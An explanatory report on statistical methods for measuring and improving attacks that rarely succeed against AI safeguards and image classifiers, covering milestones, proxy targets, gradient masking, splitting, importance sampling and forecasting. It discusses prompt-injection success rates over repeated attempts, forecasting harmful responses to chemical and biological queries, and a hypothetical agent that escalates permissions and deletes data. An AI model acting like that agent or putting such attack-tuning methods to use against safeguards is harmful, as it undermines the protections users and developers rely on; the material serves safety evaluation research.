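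Suppose a task has three milestones and an attack has a 10% chance of passing each one. Its overall success rate is 0.1%. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the estimate of this rate has a relative error of about 54%. Estimating the rate from attempts at the whole task alone would take about 3,400 attempts to reach the same precision.

Milestones reduce the number of attempts even more when comparing two attacks. If a modification raises the chance of passing the first milestone from 10% to 20%, the overall success rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. Detecting the improvement takes about 23,500 attempts per attack on the whole task, but only about 200 at the first milestone. An evaluator who doesn't know which milestone the modification affects would have to test all three, which takes about 600 attempts per attack, or somewhat more with a correction for multiple comparisons.

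*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurate these estimates are on ten multi-step tasks involving programming, logic and mathematics, mostly with GPT-4o. For each task, it compared the milestone estimate, based on 100 attempts per milestone, with the success rate in 100 complete runs. When a run counted as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in the expected order, the measured success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on one of the ten tasks. When any run with the correct final answer counted, it fell outside the interval on seven, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low.

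The estimates were too low because the formula leaves out every route to success that skips a milestone or reaches the milestones in a different order. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks in which each step depended on the last, so they expect the problem to be worse on realistic tasks. In debugging, for example, a programmer can often fix the errors in any order.

If the formula captured the same fraction of each attack's successes, the ratio between the two estimates would be right even if both estimates were too low. But a modification that helps an attack succeed in a way the formula doesn't count would look useless.

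Phuong and colleagues also proposed a method for agents that cannot pass a milestone unaided. At each step, the model suggests several actions, and an expert goes through them from most to least probable according to the model and picks the first useful one. If the expert picks the action in position i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is one half even when the model's first suggestion is always good, so a task with ten trivial steps would get an estimated success rate of about 0.1%. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, these estimates were always too low and correlated poorly with the actual success rates.

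Recent benchmarks use milestones more cautiously. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, averages about 27 checkpoints per task. It compares the computer's final state with all of them, regardless of the order in which the agent reached them. This gives credit for different routes, but the resulting score is average progress, which cannot be multiplied out into a probability of success.

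Benchmark designers also have to decide whether one serious failure should cancel all other credit. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on banking work, gives partial credit but sets the score to zero if the agent fails a mandatory requirement. A strict requirement like this brings back the floor effect, as refusals do in StrongREJECT. Without one, partial credit can hide failure on the full task. *HeLM* (2026) found that robots completed many subtasks but almost never completed most of the full tasks.

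### The size of change an attack needs

In image classification, an evaluator can measure how large a change to the image an attack needs, instead of recording only whether the attack succeeds within a fixed limit. If x is the original image and δ is the change to its pixels, the attack succeeds when the classifier mislabels x + δ and the size of δ is at most the limit, ε.

Suppose the limit is 4 units and each attack chooses a pattern of changes for each of six images. The evaluator scales each pattern up until the classifier gives the wrong label, and records its size:

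| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 9 | 12 | 7 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Modified attack | 8 | 10 | 6 | 13 | 9 | 7 |

Both attacks fail on every image at the real limit, but the modified attack needs a smaller change on all six. If the two were equally good, one of them would do better on all six only about 3% of the time. With pass-or-fail results, it could take thousands of attempts to find six cases where exactly one attack succeeds. Measuring the size of the change lets almost every image contribute to the comparison, because a large enough change will fool nearly any classifier.

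The evaluator can find each size by binary search, using only the classifier's answers. This would take about ten queries per size, or about 120 for the whole comparison. Access to the classifier's scores or weights mainly helps the attack find better patterns. With the weights, it can calculate which pixel changes would increase the loss fastest.

Researchers developed many of these measures before 2020. *RDI* (2025) traces the history, including CLEVER, a 2018 estimate of the smallest change that could fool a classifier, and methods that prove no change below a certain size can do so. These proofs set a lower limit on the size of change an attacker needs. A successful attack sets an upper limit, which better attacks bring down. The proven lower limits are often very conservative and are hard to calculate for large models.

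*RDI* proposes a robustness score that requires no attack. It compares the distance between a classifier's internal representations of different classes with the variation within each class. The score's ranking of classifiers closely matches the ranking by attack success rate, and computing it takes about a thirtieth of the time of a standard attack. This can help evaluators compare defences. But the score uses only unaltered images, so it stays the same when the attack changes and cannot show whether a modification improved the attack.

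*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write programs that break published image-classifier defences, including 51 implementations from real research projects. It keeps the limit on how much an attack may change an image, but scores each defence by the share of images on which the attack works, so partial progress counts. Two attacks of different strength can still both score zero, which is less likely with a measured distance. The benchmark also includes 24 simplified defences, and the agent that did better on these did worse on the real ones.

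The size of a change to an image has no obvious equivalent in a request to a language model, but effort is one possible substitute. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviews measures of ability based on how an agent's score rises with the money, time or text it uses. An evaluator could similarly measure how much of these resources an attack needs to reach a given score.

Measuring effort offers little advantage if more effort just means more independent attempts. The average number of attempts per success is the inverse of the success rate, so it takes as long to measure. Effort is more informative when partial progress is visible. For the 32-step network attack, AISI plots the average number of completed steps against the amount of text each model has processed and produced. An evaluator can then see whether one model needs less text than another to get equally far, even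 if neither finishes.

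## When does a gain on an easier target carry over to the real one?

Boundary test cases and proxy targets help only if a modification that does better on them also does better on the real target.

### One strength behind both targets

Suppose each attack has a single strength, s. Its chance of success is f(s) on the proxy (or its expected score, if the proxy is graded) and g(s) on the real target, and both always increase with s. A gain on the proxy then always carries over, because a modification that raises f(s) must have raised s, which also raises g(s). This holds even if the two curves have different shapes, and the evaluator doesn't need to know either one.

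The assumption guarantees the direction of the gain but not its size. Results on the proxy alone cannot confirm the assumption, because they contain no information about g.

### A gain on the proxy that is a loss on the real target

A single strength for an attack is less plausible when the defence has several parts. Suppose an attack has two strengths, u and v, that help against different parts of it. On the proxy, the log-odds of success are u + 0.2v plus a constant, so u matters more. On the real target, they are 0.3u + v plus another constant, so v matters more. The table shows three invented modifications to an attack that initially succeeds 50% of the time on the proxy and 0.10% of the time on the real target.

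| Modification | Change in u | Change in v | Success on the proxy | Success on the real target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +0.5 | 65% | 0.19% |
| B | +1.0 | −0.5 | 71% | 0.08% |
| C | −0.2 | +0.8 | 49% | 0.21% |

An evaluator who keeps whichever modification does best on the proxy will choose B, the only one that makes the attack worse on the real target, and discard C, which would have helped most. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting B's gain on the proxy takes about 83 attempts per attack, while detecting its loss on the real target takes more than 400,000.

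If small modifications changed u and v at random, with every direction equally likely, 34% of them would help on one target and hurt on the other. Each target's weights on u and v form a vector, and the two vectors are about 62 degrees apart, which gives 62/180, or 34%. The gains on the two targets would have a correlation of 0.47.

The same proxy could look far better if the evaluator tested it on a collection of existing attacks. Strong attacks may be strong in every respect, so u and v could rise and fall together. If u and v varied equally and had a correlation of 0.9 across existing attacks, the log-odds of success on the two targets would have a correlation of 0.96. A proxy can therefore separate good attacks from bad ones and still be poor at predicting how small modifications affect success on the real target.

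### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem when the outcome they care about is rare or takes years to appear. They often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure in place of heart disease, so that the trial can be smaller or shorter. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. A test of whether the treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true endpoint.

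He turned this into conditions that researchers can check against data. Leaving out his notation for time, and writing T for the true endpoint, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment, the two main ones are:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

The first condition means that once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, knowing the treatment does not help them predict the true endpoint. The second means that the surrogate helps predict the true endpoint. Prentice also had to exclude treatments that change the surrogate in ways that exactly cancel out in the average risk.

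For an attack, the first condition means that two versions with the same result on the proxy must have the same chance of success on the real target. Modification B violates this condition because it reaches 71% on the proxy but does worse on the real target. An unmodified attack that reached 71% by getting stronger in both u and v would do better on the real target.

The condition fails if a treatment affects the true endpoint through a pathway that bypasses the surrogate, so whether a surrogate is valid depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which may be a suitable surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs but is unlikely to be one for drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a proxy that works for one kind of modification may fail for another.

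It can also be hard to define a surrogate that meets the condition. Prentice considers comparing screening programmes by diagnoses of "advanced" breast cancer instead of deaths from breast cancer. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that, among women with the diagnosis, those who were screened are as likely to die as those who were not. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

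*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". It is also hard to verify. Researchers can look for a treatment effect that remains after accounting for the surrogate, but with few observed true endpoints, they will probably miss the effect even if it exists.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate involved irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors are at higher risk of sudden death if they have frequent extra heartbeats, which some drugs suppress. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether three such drugs also prevented deaths.

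The trial first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients to see whether they worked on the surrogate. They did for 1,727 patients, or 75%, and only these patients went on to the main comparison, in which the researchers randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
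|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on these drugs were about 2.5 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

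The drugs had already suppressed the extra heartbeats in every patient who entered the comparison, so a failure to suppress them cannot explain the extra deaths. The extra heartbeats also predicted sudden death, but a measure that predicts the outcome across patients may not predict what happens when a treatment changes the measure. Similarly, a proxy that ranks existing attacks well may not show whether modifying an attack helps.

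The researchers detected the harm because several percent of patients died. If an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a test with as many attempts as the trial had patients would produce only one or two successes.

### Code coverage and software bugs

Software testing offers more systematic evidence, because researchers have compared a proxy with the real target across many tools. A fuzzer looks for bugs in a program by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Bugs are rare, so developers often compare fuzzers by code coverage, which is how much of the program's code runs on those inputs. A fuzzer cannot find a bug in code that never runs, though running the code doesn't always expose the bug.

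Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each combination. Within a program, the correlation between coverage and the number of bugs found averaged 0.91. This correlation is inflated because it compares the two totals over the course of a run, and both can only rise.

The fuzzers' rankings by coverage and by bugs agreed much less. Their agreement was 0.50 after 23 hours and 0.38 after one hour, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For pairs of fuzzers that differed significantly on both measures, the share of programs on which coverage and bugs favoured different fuzzers was usually 10% to 20%, depending on the measures and the significance level.

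The disagreement fell to about 4% of programs when both differences were significant at the 0.01% level, but agreement was still weak when only the difference in coverage had to be that significant. An evaluator whose attacks almost never succeed similarly has strong evidence on the proxy and very little on the real target.

*In Bugs We Trust* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 follow-up co-written by Böhme, changed how to read these results. The researchers suspected that the bug counts were unreliable, so they repeatedly split a set of test programs into random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They did this for FuzzBench, which supplied the 2022 data, and for Magma, a collection of programs to which its developers had added 138 known bugs.

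| What the two rankings used | Agreement on FuzzBench | Agreement on Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage on both halves | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs on both halves | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage on one half, bugs on the other | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bug counts from the first half did. On Magma, where bugs were more plentiful, the two predicted it about equally well. Much of the disagreement in the earlier study may therefore have come from too few bugs rather than a poor proxy. By a standard formula, even a perfect, noise-free proxy would be expected to have an agreement of only about 0.61 (√0.37) with a measure as unreliable as the FuzzBench bug counts.

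Chance explains only part of that unreliability. A fuzzer could do very well on one program and poorly on another, so its rank depended on which programs were in each half. With just one program on each side, the agreement between bug-based rankings on FuzzBench was only 0.07. Madadi and colleagues say their comparison assumes that coverage and bugs measure the same underlying effectiveness. Some fuzzers specialise in certain programs, which is a reason to doubt that one number can describe that effectiveness.

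### When the proxy stalls but the defence is weak

A proxy can also fail by showing no progress when progress is possible. Many attacks on image classifiers use the gradient to find the small change to the pixels that raises the loss fastest, then repeat this step by step. The loss therefore both guides the attack and measures its progress. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless for guiding the attack without making the classifier much harder to fool. The loss then stops rising, and the evaluator may conclude that the defence is strong.

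This was a common mistake in the 2010s. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks, designed to get around the masking, completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other.

They also listed five warning signs, which later evaluators used to check whether an attack was working properly:

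- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with access.
- An attack that may change the image without limit still fails on some images.
- Random changes fool the classifier where the gradient-based attack fails.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

Each sign is a result that should not occur if the stronger attack is using its advantages properly. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might be incomplete, but researchers began to treat passing it as proof that a defence did not mask gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposes six automatic indicators that an attack's search has gone wrong, with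 fixes for each problem, and tries them on more than 15 models.

An evaluator can also test the attack on a weakness they have planted. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used a version of this test in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retraining the last layer of a classifier so that every image was guaranteed to have a nearby altered version that the classifier would label differently. The attack from the defence's original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to show that the defence worked.

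A better attack by Zhang and colleagues cut a defended classifier's accuracy from 62% to 11% on one standard set of images and from 48% to 14% on another. Much of the improvement came from searching for altered images on a weakened version of the defence, with one component replaced by a simple average, and then trying those images on the full defence. This change alone reduced accuracy on the first set from 54% to 33%. It helped because the weakened version was a better guide to which images would fool the full defence than the full defence's own loss.

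The defence's gradients had also looked convincing, because following them produced changes that resembled real objects. Many robust classifiers have such gradients, but Zhang and colleagues showed that an easily fooled classifier can have them too.

Their own first evaluation had an error too, which allowed changes ten times larger than the defence's stated limit. In the corrected version, they saved the final images and tested them against the original defence with a separate program. An evaluator who develops an attack on a proxy needs a similar check that the attack's successes would count under the real target's rules.

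### Checks an evaluator can run

An evaluator can look for failures of carry-over in four main ways.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rank agreement on attacks of known strength | A proxy that puts attacks in a different order from the real target | Errors on modifications smaller than the gaps between those attacks |
| Held-out test cases | Gains limited to the cases used to choose the modification | Differences between all the easy cases and the real target |
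| Several unlike proxies | Gains that depend on a peculiarity of one proxy | Obstacles that only the real target has |
| Periodic trials on the real target | Any failure to carry over, if it is large enough | Small gains and losses |

To test rank agreement, the evaluator runs several established attacks on the proxy and the real target and compares the two orders. With five attacks, a proxy unrelated to the real target would match its order only once in 120 times. The order on the real target is hard to establish. If the weakest attack succeeds 0.1% of the time and each of the others succeeds twice as often as the one before, confirming that each attack beats the one below it takes about 68,000 attempts in total at the usual statistical standard.

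With too few attempts, the measured ranking of attacks is unreliable. Suppose two attacks have success rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, and the evaluator makes 1,000 attempts with each. The better attack will have more successes only about 61% of the time. The two will tie 21% of the time, and the worse attack will come out ahead 18% of the time, so even a perfect proxy would appear wrong. The evaluator could save attempts by using attacks that differ more in strength, but agreement between the proxy and the real target on those attacks is weaker evidence that they will agree on small modifications.

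Carlini and colleagues compared two agents on simplified and real image-classifier defences, and the rankings disagreed. One agent succeeded on 75% of the simplified defences and 13% of the real ones, and the other on 54% and 21%. With only two agents and 75 defences, chance could explain some of this reversal.

Held-out test cases are cases that the evaluator never uses to choose a modification. Fresh attempts on the original cases are enough to remove gains that were only luck. Held-out cases can also reveal when a modification really helps on the original cases but not on others like them. They cannot show whether the gain extends to much harder cases. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a related distinction between direct attacks, developed on the system under test, and transfer attacks, developed on a different one. Evaluators should state which kind of attack a reported success rate describes.

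A second proxy is most useful if it is hard for different reasons from the first. In the earlier example, suppose the log-odds of success on a second proxy are 0.2u + v plus a constant, and the original attack again succeeds half the time. Modification B would lower its success rate to 43%, so an evaluator who required a gain on both proxies would reject B and keep A. In this model, any modification that improves both proxies must also improve the real target, because the real target's relative weighting of u and v lies between theirs. This is not guaranteed if the real target also depends on a third strength. Another drawback of requiring both gains is that the evaluator would reject C, which slightly lowers success on the first proxy.

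Similar proxies add much less evidence than dissimilar ones. Böhme and colleagues used three measures of coverage, and all three had an average correlation of 0.91 with the number of bugs. Because the measures count closely related things, agreement among them would be only weak evidence that coverage is a good proxy.

The evidence on agreement here comes from fuzzers and image classifiers, so it cannot show how well a proxy for a language model's safeguard agrees with the safeguard itself. An evaluator would have to measure that for the particular safeguard and kinds of modification being tested.

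Trials on the real target are the only direct check, and they require fewer attempts if the evaluator waits for several gains to build up. Suppose ten modifications each raise the odds of success on the proxy by a tenth. If all of these gains carry over in full, the odds on the real target will be about 2.6 times as high. Starting from a success rate of 0.1%, detecting this increase takes about 11,000 attempts per attack, compared with 1.65 million for a single modification. If only half of the gain in log-odds carries over, it takes about 55,000. If the trial finds no improvement, the evaluator won't know which modifications failed to carry over.

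## Can a very small success rate be estimated directly?

Trials on the real target avoid the problem of carry-over, but plain repetition requires a great many of them because nearly every attempt fails. Physicists and financial analysts also study events too rare to measure this way, and researchers have adapted some of their methods to language models. Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. Importance sampling makes the event happen more often, then corrects the estimate for that change. Extrapolation projects a trend from results that the evaluator can feasibly measure.

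### Multilevel splitting

Splitting needs a score that rises as an outcome gets closer to success. If S is the score and L₁ to Lₖ are rising thresholds, the last of which marks success, then:

P(S ≥ Lₖ) = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ Lₖ | S ≥ Lₖ₋₁)

The formula resembles the one for milestones, but it counts every success, because any outcome above the last threshold is also above all the lower ones.

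In the adaptive version, the evaluator sets the thresholds along the way:

1. Draw a large sample of outcomes and score each one.
2. Set a threshold that only the best tenth of them reach.
3. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Change each copy at random many times, rejecting any change that takes it below the threshold, so that the copies become different from one another.
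5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches the score that counts as success.

The estimate is the product of the fractions of samples that survived each round. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, split into six rounds with a survival probability of 0.1 each, and the evaluator uses 1,000 samples per round. If all the samples are independent, the relative error is about √(6 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000)), or 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million attempts for the same precision.

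This comparison makes splitting look more efficient than it is, because the 6,000 samples don't include the random changes in step 4. If each sample needed 100 changes, the total would be about 500,000 trials, still less than a thirtieth of 18 million. The copies are also never fully independent, which raises the error. The error also depends on how far apart the levels are. Three levels with a probability of 0.01 and 2,000 samples each would give a relative error of 39%.

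In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu tested splitting on language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The event was a random input making a particular token (a word or part of a word) the model's most probable next token. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. A language model gives every possible next token an internal score, so they could measure how far the target token's score was below the highest other score. The event occurs when the target token closes that gap.

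Step 4 is difficult with text because a sentence can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Parulekar and Liu instead changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally before it chooses a token. They fitted a probability distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, then used it to keep the changed activations realistic.

This makes the search much easier but introduces two sources of error. The fitted distribution may be wrong in its tails, where the rare events are, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to this. An activation that triggers the event also may not correspond to any possible input.

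Methods that search the input text directly often found no examples of the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero. Another existing method divides each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. It avoided zeros but usually gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest events. Splitting had less bias, but its errors varied more from one token to another.

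### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

Parulekar and Liu found that splitting beat the recombination method under some measures of error but not others. If the true rate is one in a billion, an estimate of zero is off by only a billionth, so its ordinary squared error is tiny. Squared error on a logarithmic scale gives every tenfold error the same penalty, but it is infinite when the estimate is zero.

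Earlier work on these models used the Itakura–Saito loss. If q is the true probability and e is the estimate, the loss is:

q/e − ln(q/e) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. This asymmetry suits a developer who would rather overestimate a risk than miss it. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. Earlier researchers avoided this by adjusting the estimates using the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not normally know.

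Parulekar and Liu propose a more general loss, the integral of (t − q)/(t + ε)^α from t = q to t = e. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α controls the penalty for underestimates. When ε is negligible, α = 1.5 penalises tenfold overestimates and underestimates equally, and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. When combining results for different events, they rescale the loss so that a tenfold error counts about the same however rare the event is.

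With α at 1.5, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. With α at 2, the recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a risk is acceptable might therefore choose a different method from a researcher who wants the most accurate estimate.

Even the probabilities treated as true in this test were uncertain. They were estimated from about 4.3 billion random inputs, so an event with a probability of one in a billion would have occurred only about four times, giving a relative error of about 48%.

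### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outcomes from a changed distribution in which success is more common. If p(x) is an outcome's original probability, q(x) is its probability under the changed distribution, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the estimate from N samples is:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the outcome's weight. Weighting corrects the estimate because an outcome counts for less if the changed distribution made it more common.

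Suppose the success probability is one in a million, and the changed distribution makes every successful outcome 100,000 times as likely. One sample in ten is then a success, and each success has a weight of 0.00001. With 1,000 samples, the relative error is about 9.5%. Plain sampling would need about 110 million attempts to reach the same error.

The method can fail badly if the changed distribution makes only some ways of succeeding more likely. Suppose half of the original success probability comes from outcomes that the changed distribution produces only once in 100,000 samples. About 99% of the time, the evaluator will see none of them in 1,000 samples, and the estimate will be about half the true value. In most of the remaining cases, one such outcome will appear, and its large weight will make the estimate about 50 times too high. The estimates are still right on average. The evaluator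 would have little warning of the error in any one run, because a typical run contains about 100 successes with equal weights.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate these two sources of error. If r is the success rate under the changed distribution, the squared relative error is:

[(1 − r) + D] / (rN)

D is zero if every successful outcome becomes more likely by the same factor, and it grows as the factors become more uneven. In both examples r is 0.1. D is zero in the example that went well, but about 2,500 in the one that went badly, where the relative error is about 500%.

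### Finding a changed distribution when every attempt fails

When nearly every sample fails, recording only whether each one succeeded gives a search algorithm almost no information about which changes make success more common. It also gives an evaluator little information about which of two attacks is better.

The ideal guide would be the probability of eventual success, given the text so far. Calculating it requires summing over every possible continuation. Yang and colleagues note that GPT-2 Small, an older language model, has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of ten tokens. Before the model has produced any text, this probability is also the one the evaluator wants to estimate.

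Yang and colleagues therefore guide the search with a separate surrogate, a graded signal that does not define success. In their example, an AI agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data. The agent must issue a delete command to cause this outcome, so a signal based on that command could guide the search even though some of the commands would fail.

This surrogate has to meet a weaker requirement than a proxy target does. A gain on a proxy is useful only if it carries over to the real target, whereas the surrogate only affects where the evaluator samples, and the final estimate counts real successes. If the surrogate also favours some failures, the evaluator wastes samples. Missing some kinds of success is more serious, because it produces the uneven weights in the example above.

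### How much importance sampling saves

Yang and colleagues tested their method on 319 events using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most of these events, a chosen token appeared somewhere in a short output. They could calculate the true probability of such events accurately from the model's token probabilities, down to about one in a billion.

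They measured error in powers of ten and reported the 95th percentile over repeated estimates. The usual average of squared relative errors can be misleading, because an underestimate adds at most 1 to the total, while an estimate 100 times the true value adds 9,801. A few dozen runs may contain no such large overestimates, which makes an unreliable method look accurate.

For single-token events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. This figure accounts for learning the changed distribution. The method needed about four times as many samples on Gemma-2 as on GPT-2 Small for comparable events.

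The savings were much smaller for events that required several tokens. The table shows the results for an event in which GPT-2 Small produces three chosen tokens in a set order within ten tokens. For these results, 95% of the estimates had to be within a factor of ten of the true value.

| True probability | Plain samples | Importance samples, after training | Overall efficiency compared with plain sampling |
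|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26% | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
| 0.010% | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 times |
| 0.0030% | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| 0.00058% | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times |
| 0.00013% | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

For the most common event, importance sampling took about 60 times as much computation as plain sampling because it required training. The method may therefore not be worthwhile for an attack that succeeds as often as once in 1,000 attempts. When the three tokens could appear in any order, the largest overall gain was only 11-fold, because the changed distribution had to cover more ways to succeed.

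Another importance-sampling method requires a graded score for each text and the ability to restart the model partway through a text. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a small model trained on children's stories, and one of the rare events studied was a story that was very hard to read. The method samples from distributions that multiply each text's original probability by exp(−λφ), where φ is the text's score and λ controls the strength of the change. The sampler repeatedly cuts off the end of a text, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects it. Yang and colleagues tried the method on their single-token events and found it accurate for moderately common ones, but it recorded no successes on events rarer than about one in 100,000. Because the method competes with their own, an independent comparison would be more convincing.

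Of these studies, the one by Angell and colleagues (2026) comes closest to testing a safeguard. It estimates the chance that a fixed request gets a harmful response. According to Yang and colleagues, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for probabilities of around one in 10,000. However, it requires existing examples of the harmful behaviour, which an evaluator whose attacks have all failed would not have.

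### Forecasting the most successful query

An evaluator may care less about an average success rate than about whether any of a large number of queries will work. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict this from a much smaller set of queries, each of which has its own probability, p, of producing the unwanted behaviour. They convert p to a score:

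ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then for large n:

ψ(n) = c + d ln n

Jones and colleagues estimate c and d from the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the line to larger values of n. Suppose one query in 100 has a success probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 100,000. The line predicts that one query in 100,000 will have a probability above about one in 3,000.

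A test of the method used automatically generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. It used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some of the others were very inaccurate. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so this one tends to overestimate, which is probably the safer error for a developer.

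Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific output, which Jones and colleagues could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling any responses. An evaluator who sees only the responses has to estimate each p by sampling repeatedly. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller test, sampling at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries. The forecasts were still fairly accurate, but the test required at least a million responses.

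The method also assumes that future queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who learns from failures would violate this assumption.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to predict which of two query-generating models would find the more successful query for the same cost. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two highest probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, but a small modification to an attack would normally make far less difference than that.

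### Success over many attempts

The earlier formula for the chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, applies to a single goal. To find the average chance over many goals, one applies the formula to each goal separately and then averages the results. Putting the average success rate into the formula instead gives too high a result if the goals differ in difficulty, because repeated attempts quickly succeed on the easy goals and leave mostly hard ones.

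Attacks can succeed far more often when the attacker has many attempts instead of one. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Anthropic's model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100 in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat labels the same rates as results for coding, but that label is doubtful because VentureBeat also gives 4.7% as the model's score on Gray Swan's general benchmark.

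| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported success rate | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |
| Every case has a 4.7% chance per attempt | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| 63% of cases have a 7.5% chance, the rest have none | 4.7% | 34% | 63% |

The last row fits well, but it doesn't prove that 37% of the cases are impossible. If each of them had a success rate of one in 10,000 per attempt, the figures in the table would hardly change. After 10,000 attempts, however, the overall success rate would be about 86% instead of 63%. A hundred attempts per case are too few to distinguish these possibilities. The attempts also may not have been independent, which could produce a similar pattern.

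More recent models show a similar but smaller gap. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives attack success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, where equal difficulty would give about 3.0%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates are 0.5% and 5.5%, where equal difficulty would give about 7.2%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how the hardest goals determine the trend in the average success rate as the number of attempts, k, grows. Earlier studies had found that the negative logarithm of this average often falls as a power law, k^(−b). For any single goal, the negative logarithm of the success rate falls much faster, roughly exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the power law holds for the average if the density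 of goals with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. A smaller b means that more goals have tiny success probabilities, so the average rises more slowly.

Attacks on the model Llama 3 8B were an exception, improving faster than a power law because they succeeded on every prompt within the number of attempts allowed. No group of nearly impossible prompts slowed the average improvement.

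This suggests estimating the distribution of success probabilities instead of extending the overall curve. An evaluator whose 100 attempts at a goal all fail cannot tell whether the goal's success rate is one in 1,000 or one in a million, but can count how many goals had no successes. Schaeffer and colleagues include that count when they fit the distribution. On simulated data, their estimates of b had about a tenth of the relative error of estimates from the overall curve.

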